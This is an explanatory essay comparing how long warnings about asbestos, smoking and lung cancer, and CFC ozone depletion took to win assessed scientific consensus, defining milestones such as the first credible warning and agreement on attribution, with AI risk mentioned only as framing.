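# How long scientific warnings took to become consensus: smoking, ozone, acid rain, greenhouse warming and AI risk

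## What counts as a first warning, and what counts as consensus?

After the first sound evidence of a harm appears, it usually takes a long time, sometimes decades, for an official expert panel to declare the harm real and name its cause. This delay has become part of the current debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some people take the lack of official agreement as a sign that the warning is weak, while others reply that true warnings have often taken as long to be accepted. Four older warnings, about smoking, ozone, acid rain and greenhouse warming, are now settled and allow a comparison.

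Cigarette smoke carries cancer-causing substances into the lungs, and people who smoke for decades are many times more likely to get lung cancer than people who never smoked. The cancer usually appears 20 years or more after the first cigarette, so smokers and their doctors had no obvious reason to connect the two. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases. Manufacturers put these gases into refrigerators and spray cans because they react with almost nothing at ground level. In the stratosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

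Power stations that burn coal or oil release sulphur dioxide, because these fuels contain sulphur. The wind can carry it across several countries while it turns to acid. The acid falls in rain and snow, and fish die in lakes where the surrounding soil and rock cannot neutralise it. Burning coal, oil and gas also releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off. As carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, the planet's surface warms.

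### Why a delay has no single length

How long any of these claims took to win acceptance depends on what counts as the first warning and what counts as consensus. An idea can be published long before anyone has the instruments to test it. As for consensus, a panel can accept that a gas would destroy ozone, because the chemistry is sound, years before anyone has measured a loss.

Two defensible dates for the first warning about greenhouse warming are sixty years apart. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, dated the first scientifically credible warning to 1897, apparently meaning the 1896 paper in which the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius argued that burning more coal could raise the Earth's surface temperature. A committee of the US National Academies traced the first American concern to 1957, when Roger Revelle and Hans Suess wrote that humans were engaged in a "large-scale geophysical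 experiment".

The same difficulty arises in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen histories of hazards. The Agency asked every author four questions, starting with "When was the first credible scientific 'early warning' of potential harm?" The others were about what the authorities did, the costs of their action or inaction, and what later decision-makers could learn. Each author had to decide what "credible" meant. For CFCs, the Agency's preface gives 1974 but acknowledges that some may argue there were important clues earlier.

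Many of the European Environment Agency's chapter authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had carried out the first cohort study of workers exposed to it. The agency told readers about this involvement and explained that it had wanted people who already knew their case in depth. Such authors know where to find the early documents, but they may also favour an early date because it makes the neglect look worse.

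The European Environment Agency's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, also used a different endpoint, measuring the time from the identification of a problem to effective action. It found gaps of many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. Action can come before or after agreement, so histories of regulation and agreement need to measure them separately. In 1854 the London authorities took the handle off the Broad Street water pump the day after the physician John Snow blamed its water for a cholera outbreak. The Royal College of Physicians had examined Snow's theory and called it "untenable", and another thirty years passed before Robert Koch announced the bacterium responsible.

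### The milestones

Five events mark the passage from idea to accepted finding.

- A *precursor* is an early statement of the idea that started no continuous research.
- The *first credible warning* is the first published evidence of a harm, or the first worked-out mechanism for it, that did start continuous research.
- *Agreement on mechanism* comes when an assessment body accepts that the cause would produce the harm. An *assessment body* is a panel that a government, academy or international organisation appoints to judge the whole evidence on a question.
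- A *decisive observation* is a measurement or experiment that the main rival explanations cannot account for and that moves an assessment body. A *rival explanation* is another cause that would produce the same observations.
- *Agreement on attribution* comes when an assessment body accepts that harm already observed is due to the cause.

The *lag*, with no further qualification, is the number of years from the first credible warning to agreement on attribution.

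### Asbestos, 1898 to 1998

Asbestos has a long enough history to show how the milestones work, though it is not one of the four hazards. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, wrote of "the evil effects of asbestos dust". A microscope had shown that the dust particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. In *Asbestos*, their chapter for the Agency, Gee and Greenberg treat her account as the earliest of the hazard.

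In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at a London hospital, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. A government inquiry into compensation for industrial disease heard about the case in 1906 and left asbestos off its list. That same year, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile works. The British Factory Department investigated in 1912 and 1917, and both times found too little evidence to justify further action.

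The historian Peter Bartrip argued in *Too little, too late* (1998) that later writers have made far too much of these documents. He pointed out that the asbestos passage in the 1899 inspectors' report filled less than six lines of a 536-page volume. A 1902 book on dangerous trades mentioned asbestos once in 891 pages, and in 1929 a chest specialist complained of finding nothing about it in the standard works on lung disease. In Bartrip's view, no compelling medical evidence existed until the late 1920s, and the scattered remarks look like a warning only in hindsight. One of the main works he criticised was an earlier article by Morris Greenberg, who later co-wrote the Agency's chapter.

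Gee and Greenberg argue that officials ignored the inspectors' warnings, though nobody had refuted them, and never ordered the long-term surveys of workers that would have been possible at the time. Deane herself wrote that only reliable comparative statistics of mortality would be convincing proof, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them for a given factory.

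Much of this dispute is about blame, and the milestones can be applied without settling it. Deane's report counts as a precursor because it started no line of research, whether or not officials should have investigated in 1898. Tweedale and Hansen, in *Protecting the Workers*, also found that the evidence before the early government inquiry aroused no widespread interest, and that medical knowledge grew markedly during the 1920s.

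The first credible warning came in 1924. Nellie Kershaw, who had spun asbestos yarn in a Rochdale factory, died that year at 33. The pathologist William Cooke found asbestos fibres in her scarred lungs and described the case in the *British Medical Journal*. In *The Asbestos Story*, Newman Taylor dates public awareness of the hazard from her death. This time the research continued. Cooke published a second paper in 1927, a doctor in Leeds wrote a thesis on local cases, and in 1928 the Factory Inspectorate opened an inquiry prompted by a sick asbestos worker in a Glasgow hospital.

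That inquiry produced the decisive observation. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers and published the results in 1930 with the factory inspector C. W. Price. About a quarter of the workers had asbestosis, the lung scarring that the dust causes. The figure was 66% among those with 20 years or more in the trade and zero among those with less than four. The main rival explanation was tuberculosis, which doctors easily confused with asbestosis, but tuberculosis does not easily explain so steep a rise with years of exposure, and Merewether had dismissed age and sex as risk factors. Two inspectors are a small assessment body by later standards, but the department accepted their finding and the government issued dust regulations in 1931. Agreement on mechanism and attribution arrived at the same time because there were sick workers to examine from the start. The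 lag for asbestosis is therefore six years, though counting from Deane would make it 32.

The link between asbestos and lung cancer needs its own timeline. Doctors in the United States and Britain reported lung cancers in asbestos workers in 1935, and by 1938 the German authorities had accepted that asbestos was the cause. Lung cancer was still fairly rare then, which made a cluster of cases easier to interpret. By the 1950s it was common, and smoking had become a rival explanation. In later studies, smoking alone raised the risk tenfold and asbestos alone fivefold. The epidemiologist Richard Doll found in 1955 that Rochdale asbestos workers with 20 years or more of exposure had ten times the expected risk. The British government took about 30 more years to accept asbestos lung cancer as a disease deserving compensation, and then only in patients who also had asbestosis. Official acceptance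 therefore came more than four decades later in Britain than in Germany.

The starting date is again hard to fix for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Gee and Greenberg describe a 1960 paper that traced asbestos exposure in all but two of 47 South African patients, and say that most experts accepted the causal link by 1964. An article in The Independent gives a figure of 25 years, counted from the disease's emergence in the early 1940s.

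Britain decided to ban asbestos entirely in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report. That gap is a fair measure of how slowly government acted, but scientists were answering several separate questions during that time, and they settled some of them decades before the ban. Governments also didn't legally have to wait for consensus before banning asbestos. When Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, the appeal judges held in 2001 that a country may base health measures on respected scientific opinion that only a minority of scientists share.

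### What an assessment body does

In the United States, the National Research Council alone produces more than 200 assessments a year, according to CAI's *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019), a radio station's item on the historian Naomi Oreskes's work on such reports. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) defines an assessment as a collective process in which experts review, analyse and synthesise existing knowledge to meet the needs of its users. Scientists doing ordinary research report observations and experimental results, whereas an assessment requires them to agree on what those results show when taken together. In a well-run assessment, a government or treaty organisation sets the question. Specialists from the relevant fields go through the evidence, agree on what it supports, and state how uncertain they are. Independent reviewers then criticise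 the draft.

A survey of scientists, by contrast, collects separate opinions. Respondents need not have read the evidence outside their specialty or answered colleagues' objections. An open letter or petition gathers only people who agree with it, so the signatures don't show how many others read it and declined. A tally of papers for and against a claim includes the same data ten times if ten papers rely on it. A survey may well detect a change of mind before any panel meets, and for a young subject it may be the best evidence available. But it does not commit an official institution to a reasoned judgement that critics can check against the evidence. *Assessed consensus* means a formal judgement of that kind that the claim is correct.

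Official panels make mistakes too, as Snow's case and the 1906 inquiry show. Governments can also put pressure on the panels they appoint. The National Research Council's committee reported scepticism, particularly among scientists, about a series of US climate assessments that senior officials had to approve before release. An official finding shows when an institution accepted a claim, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

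The date of consensus also depends on how strong the wording must be. The Agency's editors set out several levels of proof, from "scientific suspicion of risk" to "beyond all reasonable doubt". They put the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, at "balance of evidence". By 2007 the panel had "very high confidence" that the net effect of human activity since 1750 had been to warm the planet. Requiring the stronger wording adds twelve years to the delay.

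### One rule for all four cases

The first warning dates from the publication of the first evidence, or the first worked-out mechanism, that led to continuous research. Consensus dates from the first formal finding by an assessment body, in any country, that harm already observed is due to the cause. A finding on the balance of evidence is enough. If a firmer finding came later, or another country's panel took longer, that date should be listed too.

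Under this rule Arrhenius is a precursor. Nobody could yet measure carbon dioxide in the air accurately, and Grassl and Metz recount that the debate lapsed after a few follow-up papers, mostly his own. Guy Callendar is also a precursor. In 1938 he linked rising carbon dioxide to warming already observed, but fellow meteorologists did not believe the rise was real. The count for warming starts in 1957, when Revelle and Suess published and Charles David Keeling was beginning the regular measurements that have continued since.

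Under the rule, the first warning about acid rain dates from 1968, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén's full scientific report appeared (Semb, *Sulphur dioxide*). Odén had already presented the subject to the public in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* on 24 October 1967, according to the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, but other researchers could not check the evidence from a newspaper article as they could from a report.

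Without a common rule, the choice of dates could produce almost any result. A writer who counted from a precursor for asbestos and from a mature paper for CFCs would find a large difference in lag created by the choice of starting points. The rule's drawback is that a sound warning everybody ignored counts as a precursor, so neglect by the authorities shortens the measured lag. Anyone who thinks Deane deserved a hearing in 1898 will find six years perversely short for asbestosis, which is a good reason to give the precursor's date alongside every lag.

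The four cases were chosen because their warnings proved right, so their lags show how long true warnings took to become consensus, but not how often warnings turn out to be true.

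## How did the link between smoking and lung cancer come to be accepted?

In 1912 the New York physician Isaac Adler published a book on lung tumours in which he named tobacco as a possible cause. The disease was so rare that he could find fewer than 400 cases in the world's medical literature, and nobody followed up his suggestion. In 1938 the American biologist Raymond Pearl used data on about 7,000 adults (Jha, 2020, *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*) to show that smokers died younger than non-smokers, but he did not look at lung cancer separately.

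The first direct comparisons came from Germany. In 1939 Franz Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of similar age. Three of the cancer patients were non-smokers and 56 were heavy smokers, while the healthy group had 14 non-smokers and 31 heavy smokers. Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger published a second German study in 1943. English-speaking researchers rarely cited either study, which Jha attributes partly to the war.

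Many doctors also doubted that lung cancer was really becoming more common. Recorded deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, but doctors might simply have been recognising a disease that their predecessors had mistaken for bronchitis. The medical statistician Percy Stocks answered in 1947 that deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Smoking was hard to suspect because it was so ordinary. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*), so doctors had no reason to find it odd that nearly all their lung cancer patients smoked.

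Statistical evidence also had little standing in medicine. In the 1930s Ernest Kennaway, a cancer researcher, examined many post-mortem certificates, and his results pointed towards cigarettes. Berridge (2007) writes in *Medicine and the Public* that they carried little weight because few people then regarded a correlation as a legitimate explanation of a disease. All of this work before 1950 therefore counts as a precursor.

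### Comparing patients' pasts

In February 1947 the British government's Medical Research Council held a conference on the rise in lung cancer and agreed to start a large investigation. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill and the physician Richard Doll carried it out. Doll expected the cause to be the tarring of roads (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014, *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*).

Doll and Hill's *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) was a *case-control study*, which compares the past of people who already have a disease (the cases) with that of similar people who do not (the controls). Between April 1948 and October 1949, four hospital social workers interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each patient they found a control of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital, who had a disease other than cancer. Anyone who had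 smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 male controls. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million. Among the women, 19 of the 60 cancer patients and 32 of the 60 controls were non-smokers. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

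A case-control study doesn't directly show how likely a smoker is to fall ill, because the investigators decide how many sick and well people to interview. In the early 1950s, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield showed how to use such a study to compare the risks for smokers and non-smokers. Doll and Hill's male cancer patients included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, or about 324 to 1, while the controls included 622 and 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing 324 by 23 gives an *odds ratio* of 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so smoking was associated with roughly 14 times the risk of lung cancer among these men. Because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, the true figure could be much higher or lower.

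Doll and Hill spent much of their paper looking for ways they might have fooled themselves. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had been diagnosed with lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder for a history of smoking. Mistaken diagnoses made it possible to test for this bias. Doctors later found that 209 of the patients interviewed as lung cancer cases did not have the disease. These patients' smoking habits matched those of other patients without lung cancer and differed sharply from those of the true cases.

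Doll and Hill reported one anomaly, which they left unexplained. Inhaling would be expected to increase the risk, but among the smokers, 61.6% of the lung cancer patients said that they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the controls. Doll and Hill ruled out cancer as a cause of smoking, because the habit always came first, and they could think of no common cause of both. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal*, a little more cautiously called smoking the most likely of the suggested causes.

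Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published similar results a few months earlier. Only 1.3% of the 605 men with lung cancer in their study were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients of the same ages. Alberg and colleagues report that all five case-control studies published in 1950 found a strong link, and credit these studies with starting the concentrated research that followed. The first credible warning therefore dates from 1950.

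### Following smokers forward in time

In all these studies, researchers asked patients about smoking after they had fallen ill. In a *cohort study*, researchers first record the habits of a large group of people and then wait to see who gets the disease. Because nobody yet knows who will fall ill, the diagnosis cannot influence what people remember or how interviewers question them. The method also gives death rates directly.

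Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking, and some 40,000 replied. In the United States, E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men aged 50 to 69. Both teams published first results in 1954 and fuller ones over the next four years. Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the head of the US Public Health Service, later reviewed the fuller results in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*. He reported that 84 of the male British doctors aged 35 and over had died of lung cancer by 1956. The annual death rate from the disease was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers.

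Hammond and Horn's figures were similar. Over 44 months, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among men who had smoked only cigarettes, about ten times as high. Stopping smoking lowered the rate. Counting only the best-confirmed cases, it was 157 among men who still smoked a pack or more a day and about 60 among men who had once smoked as much but had quit at least ten years earlier.

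Joseph Berkson, an American medical statistician, objected that the people who enrolled might not be typical. If the non-smokers among them were unusually healthy, smokers would look worse by comparison even if cigarettes were harmless. But that advantage should fade over time as the healthy recruits begin to fall ill like everyone else. In a third cohort, of Americans with government life insurance, the ratio instead grew from 9.9 after three years to 12.0 after six.

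The cohort studies were the closest thing to a decisive observation in this case. They ruled out faulty memory and biased interviewing as explanations for the link, and every official finding that smoking causes lung cancer came after them. But they could not show why some people smoked and others didn't, so they did not rule out the most serious objection.

### Fisher's rival explanations

Ronald Fisher was a leading geneticist and had founded much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomised experiments. He accepted that smokers had more lung cancer but objected to the inference that smoking caused it. Fisher (1958) argued in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that if A and B occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or some third thing may cause both. An experimenter can exclude the last two possibilities by assigning A at random. Nobody could order a thousand teenagers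 to smoke 30 cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke at all, so those possibilities stayed open. Nineteen investigations had by then confirmed Hill's findings, but Fisher thought they merely repeated the same kind of evidence. He contrasted them with John Snow's work on cholera, which had drawn on many different kinds of inquiry.

Fisher suggested that cancer might be a cause of smoking. A pre-cancerous condition lasts for years and involves slight inflammation, and he thought this irritation might lead a person to reach for a cigarette. This answered Doll and Hill's point that smoking came before the disease, because they had dated the disease from its first symptoms.

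Fisher put more effort into the idea that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He supported it with data on twins in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959). Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins about half. In a German sample of men, 24% of the identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of the fraternal pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher then obtained British data on 53 pairs of identical female twins. Smoking habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs raised together, so imitation could not explain the resemblance.

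He also returned to the anomaly about inhaling. He used Doll and Hill's original counts to compare men who had smoked similar amounts, and calculated that if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the male inhalers should have had lung cancer, but only 399 did. He wrote sarcastically that if an association proved a cause, the Medical Research Council should tell the public that inhaling prevented lung cancer.

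Fisher conceded that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. He thought smoking could not explain it either, because smoking had increased more among women than among men, while lung cancer had increased less. He did not account for the long delay between starting to smoke and developing lung cancer. Women had taken up smoking in large numbers only in the 1920s and 1930s, and most of those who had reached the usual age for lung cancer had smoked little or not at all.

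### How common would a hidden cause have to be?

Cornfield and five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, replied to the critics in 1959. They could not prove that no hidden factor existed, but they could work out what such a factor would have to be like to explain the link. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, sees this as an early example of measuring the possible effect of an unobserved factor.

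Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene, X, causes the extra lung cancer. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry X and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do, and let carriers have r times the risk of everyone else. If a person without X has a risk of 1, the average risk is 1 + p₁(r − 1) among smokers and 1 + p₀(r − 1) among non-smokers. A cohort study would then show the ratio

R = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)].

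However dangerous the gene is, R stays below p₁/p₀. A gene carried by 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers could make smokers at most three times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, even if only carriers got it. To explain a ninefold risk, X would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carried X, a ninefold difference, and carriers had 100 times the risk of non-carriers, R would be only about 7.7.

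This rules out any common gene. If one non-smoker in five carried X, more than 180% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. The heaviest smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be more than 60 times as common among them, and fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could have it.

Fisher had shown that genes have some influence on smoking, but he had no evidence that the same genes raised the risk of lung cancer. Nobody could name a factor that came near the required frequencies. Fisher had also argued that the higher risk of heavy smokers and the lower risk of ex-smokers were not further evidence that smoking causes cancer, because any theory that explained the main association would explain them too. But a genetic theory can explain them only by also assuming that some genes set how much a person smokes, and that others both help people to give up and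 protect them from cancer. If smoke causes the disease, both patterns would be expected without extra assumptions.

Four later case-control studies partly resolved the puzzle about inhaling. They found that lung cancer was more common among smokers who inhaled than among those who didn't, though the difference was smaller among the heaviest smokers, and no one could immediately explain why.

### The official findings

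| Date | Body | Conclusion on lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| June 1957 | Study Group on Smoking and Health (United States) | Smoking is "beyond reasonable doubt" a cause of the rise in epidermoid cancer, a common type |
| June 1957 | Medical Research Council (Britain) | Direct cause and effect is the most reasonable interpretation |
| July 1957 | US Surgeon General | The evidence increasingly indicates that excessive smoking is one cause |
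| November 1959 | US Surgeon General | Smoking is the principal cause of the increase |
| March 1962 | Royal College of Physicians (Britain) | Smoking is an important cause |
| January 1964 | Surgeon General's Advisory Committee (United States) | Smoking causes lung cancer in men and far outweighs all other factors |

Two federal research institutes and two medical charities set up the American study group in 1956. Its seven members reviewed the literature and questioned specialists over six two-day conferences. In Britain, a junior health minister told Parliament on 27 June 1957 that the government accepted the Medical Research Council's conclusion.

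The Royal College of Physicians refused to take up the subject in 1956. Its president, Lord Brain, told a colleague that every doctor must already know of Doll and Hill's work and that he doubted whether advising the public was the College's job. The College began work on the subject in 1959. Berridge attributes the change to Brain's successor, Robert Platt, who wanted the profession to speak to the public, and to a senior official in the Ministry of Health who was frustrated by the ministry's inaction.

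The British report also prompted action in the United States. Four American health organisations had asked President John F. Kennedy for a commission in 1961, but his health officials were reluctant. They said that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer smoking caused and how much of it a reduction in smoking would prevent. When asked about the report in 1962, Kennedy had not heard of it and promised an answer. Two weeks later, Surgeon General Luther Terry announced an advisory committee, which some campaigners saw as another delaying tactic.

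### How the 1964 committee reached its verdict

Terry wanted a panel that nobody could call biased. His staff began with about 150 scientists and doctors who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which represented the cigarette companies, could each strike out any name without giving a reason. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) points out that this process excluded everyone who had done the main research. The industry had recommended two of the ten people chosen. The panel had only one epidemiologist and one statistician, both heavy smokers.

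Before going through the evidence, the members agreed on five criteria for deciding whether an association was causal.

- *Consistency* means that studies using different methods agree. The committee counted 29 case-control studies and seven cohort studies and reported that all of them linked smoking with lung cancer.
- *Strength* is the size of the difference in risk. On average, smokers in the seven cohort studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, and the individual ratios ran from 4.9 to 20.2.
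- *Specificity* is how closely the suspected cause goes with this disease in particular. The committee reckoned that smoking accounted for about 90% of lung cancer in men. The link with most other diseases was much weaker.
- *Temporal relationship* means that the cause comes first. Smokers usually started decades before their cancers appeared. The members acknowledged that the earliest changes in the cells might predate the first cigarette but knew of no evidence that they did.
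- *Coherence* means that the claim fits everything else known about the disease. Risk rose with the number of cigarettes and fell after people stopped. Pathologists found abnormal cells most often in the lungs of the heaviest smokers. Countries where people had smoked more in 1930 tended to have more lung cancer in 1950.

The United States had less lung cancer than expected from its cigarette consumption. One explanation was that Americans smoked less of each cigarette, throwing away butts that averaged 31 millimetres, compared with 19 in Britain.

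The case-control studies agreed slightly less than the committee's count implied. Parascandola and colleagues went back to the original papers and listed 24 such studies, all positive. But when they pooled the data, they reported individual odds ratios from 0.8 to 35.4, and two results were not statistically significant. The combined odds ratio was still 5.4, far too high for a few weak studies to change the conclusion.

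The largest gap in the evidence was in the animal research. Cigarette tar caused skin cancer in laboratory animals, but ten experiments in which researchers applied tobacco products to animals' lungs or windpipes gave negative or uncertain results. Attempts to produce lung cancer by making animals breathe smoke had also largely failed. The committee therefore accepted that smoking caused lung cancer in people before anyone knew in detail how it did so.

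Its standard of proof was high. It found the evidence insufficient for cancers of the oesophagus and bladder, where the average mortality ratios in the cohort studies were 3.4 and 1.9. A 1982 Surgeon General's report accepted the link with oesophageal cancer but still not with bladder cancer. Parascandola and colleagues note that later research has clearly tied both diseases to smoking. They also found that the two panels applied their criteria unevenly and never accepted a cause when the pooled odds ratio was below 3. A panel this strict rarely identifies a false cause, but it may take decades to recognise a real hazard with a moderate effect.

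### Was the question settled in 1957 or in 1964?

By the rule used for all four cases, agreement on attribution came in 1957, when two government-backed bodies found that smoking was causing lung cancer. The lag from 1950 is seven years. It would be 18 years if counted from Müller and 45 if counted from Adler. Müller is a better starting point than Adler because he used the right method and reached the right answer. The war may explain why so few people built on his work.

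There are also good reasons to treat 1964 as the turning point, as many accounts do. Two of the seven members of the 1957 study group, Abraham Lilienfeld and Michael Shimkin, were among Cornfield's co-authors two years later, so a sceptic could say that supporters of the claim had been judging it. Fisher wrote in 1957 that none of the statisticians he knew thought the matter settled. In 1964, a panel whose membership the tobacco industry had helped to vet reached the same conclusion as the study group, and no member wrote a dissent. Using 1964 as the end point doubles the lag from seven years to 14.

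Between the two dates, the evidence grew mainly in quantity and the conclusion about men hardly changed, so 1957 is the better date for the scientific finding. From the later date, it was very hard for an American official to call the question open.

### What the tobacco industry did

According to Alberg and colleagues, the tobacco companies' internal records show that they followed the research closely and knew it was right. In public, they campaigned for decades to persuade smokers that the question was an "open controversy". They also funded prominent critics, including Fisher and Berkson. On 12 July 1957, the day of the Surgeon General's first statement, Clarence Little, the chief scientific spokesman for the industry's research committee, questioned whether there was enough evidence to establish a simple cause. The funding is a good reason to check Fisher's arguments carefully, but it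 does not show they were wrong. Cornfield used his calculation to answer the genetic argument on its merits.

Cornfield and his co-authors wrote that people would generally have regarded the evidence as beyond dispute if the product had been new and had not supported "a large industry, skilled in the arts of mass persuasion". That may well be true of the public, but it is less convincing for the expert panels, at least before 1957. The cohort studies could not report until enough of their subjects had died, and the first official findings came only three years after the first cohort results.

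The industry's influence from 1957 to 1964 is harder to judge. Parascandola and colleagues think its criticism may have made the 1964 committee more cautious, though the committee still reached a firm verdict. Other things also slowed acceptance. Medical scientists had learned to identify causes by isolating a germ and reproducing the disease in the laboratory. This method could not be applied to smoking, and the statistical methods that replaced it were new to most of them. Berridge adds that in Britain tobacco was an important source of government revenue, and politicians worried about telling voters to give up a habit that most people considered normal.

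The campaign continued long after experts had agreed and governments had begun to require warning labels. Twenty years after the 1964 report, industry-funded critics were still publicly disputing its reasoning.

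## How did the claim that CFCs destroy ozone come to be accepted?

The warning about CFCs came from a calculation, before anyone had measured any harm, whereas research on smoking began with people who were already ill. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to CFCs in the atmosphere.

The air contained roughly as much CFC as factories had ever made, so nothing near the ground could be removing the gases quickly. Rain does not wash them out because they barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them down. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, drifting slowly upwards until sunlight released their chlorine at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres.

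An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃) and an ordinary oxygen molecule has two (O₂). The stratosphere also contains some single oxygen atoms (O). A chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide gives that atom to a single oxygen atom. Together, the reactions remove an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom that could have formed another, but the chlorine atom remains and can repeat the cycle. The number of times it does so is the *chain length*. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, used 10,000 as an example. With a chain that long, a gas present at about one part per billion can control the amount of another present at ten parts per million.

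The cycle stops when the chlorine reacts with something else. Methane, for example, turns it into hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. The chlorine stays in this form until hydroxyl (OH), a highly reactive fragment of a water molecule, breaks up the HCl. Chemists call compounds that hold chlorine in this way *reservoirs*. How much ozone CFCs would destroy depended largely on how much of the chlorine was in reservoirs at any moment.

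Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with nitrogen oxides, which other chemists had recently shown to destroy ozone through a similar cycle. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Molina and Rowland did not calculate the percentage of ozone that would be lost, but an earlier study had estimated that high-flying aircraft releasing nitric oxide at that rate would reduce total ozone by 6%.

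Molina and Rowland warned that any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, because the gases rise so slowly. They also cautioned that they had considered only reactions between gases. Chemists knew almost nothing about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere, and those reactions later proved far more important than expected.

### The official estimates, 1976 to 1984

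The US National Academy of Sciences released its first two reports on CFCs and ozone on 13 September 1976. According to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977), one dealt mainly with the chemistry, modelling and measurement of the gases, and the other, issued by the parent committee, covered their environmental effects. The Academy's main figure was the percentage by which the world's total ozone would eventually fall if CFC emissions continued.

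| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The 1976 panel accepted that CFCs would reduce ozone when it estimated the loss. Agreement on the mechanism therefore came only two years after the first credible warning, but the size of the effect remained very uncertain. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the 1979 panel expected half of the loss to occur within 30 years. A British government report objected that scientists understood too little about ozone depletion for such estimates to mean much.

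The British had a point. A NASA study summarised by the European Commission (1980) put the most probable ozone loss at 15 to 18%, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 7.5 and 29.8%. By 1984 the Academy's estimate was well below 7.5%. NASA had evidently allowed for too little uncertainty in the chemical data.

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept revising the speeds of the reactions. Between 1979 and 1981, laboratory measurements showed that several reactions used up hydroxyl faster than chemists had thought. The models then had less hydroxyl to release chlorine from reservoirs, so more of the chlorine stayed in them. In a paper the Academy had commissioned for its 1982 report, Cicerone put the calculated ozone loss at perhaps 6% and said he expected the estimates to keep oscillating. Nobody had yet detected some of the compounds the calculations depended on, including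 chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), another reservoir.

The theory was more certain than the estimates of how much ozone would be lost. Cicerone found that field measurements had supported every part of Molina and Rowland's argument. He saw no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone about 40 kilometres up. The change in total ozone was harder to predict, because extra ozone might form lower down and offset most of the loss.

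The National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) was meant to help the US Environmental Protection Agency with the report it had to make to Congress every two years by law. An official who followed only the main estimate would have seen the expected ozone loss shrink by at least three-quarters between 1979 and 1984. Some governments had already restricted CFC spray cans, and the lower estimates gave them less reason to go further.

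Most of these estimates came from *one-dimensional models*, which calculate how the air changes with height but use a single average for each height. These models therefore could not represent the poles or the polar winter. By the early 1980s there were also two-dimensional models, which added latitude. They gave almost the same global loss, but they included much the same chemistry.

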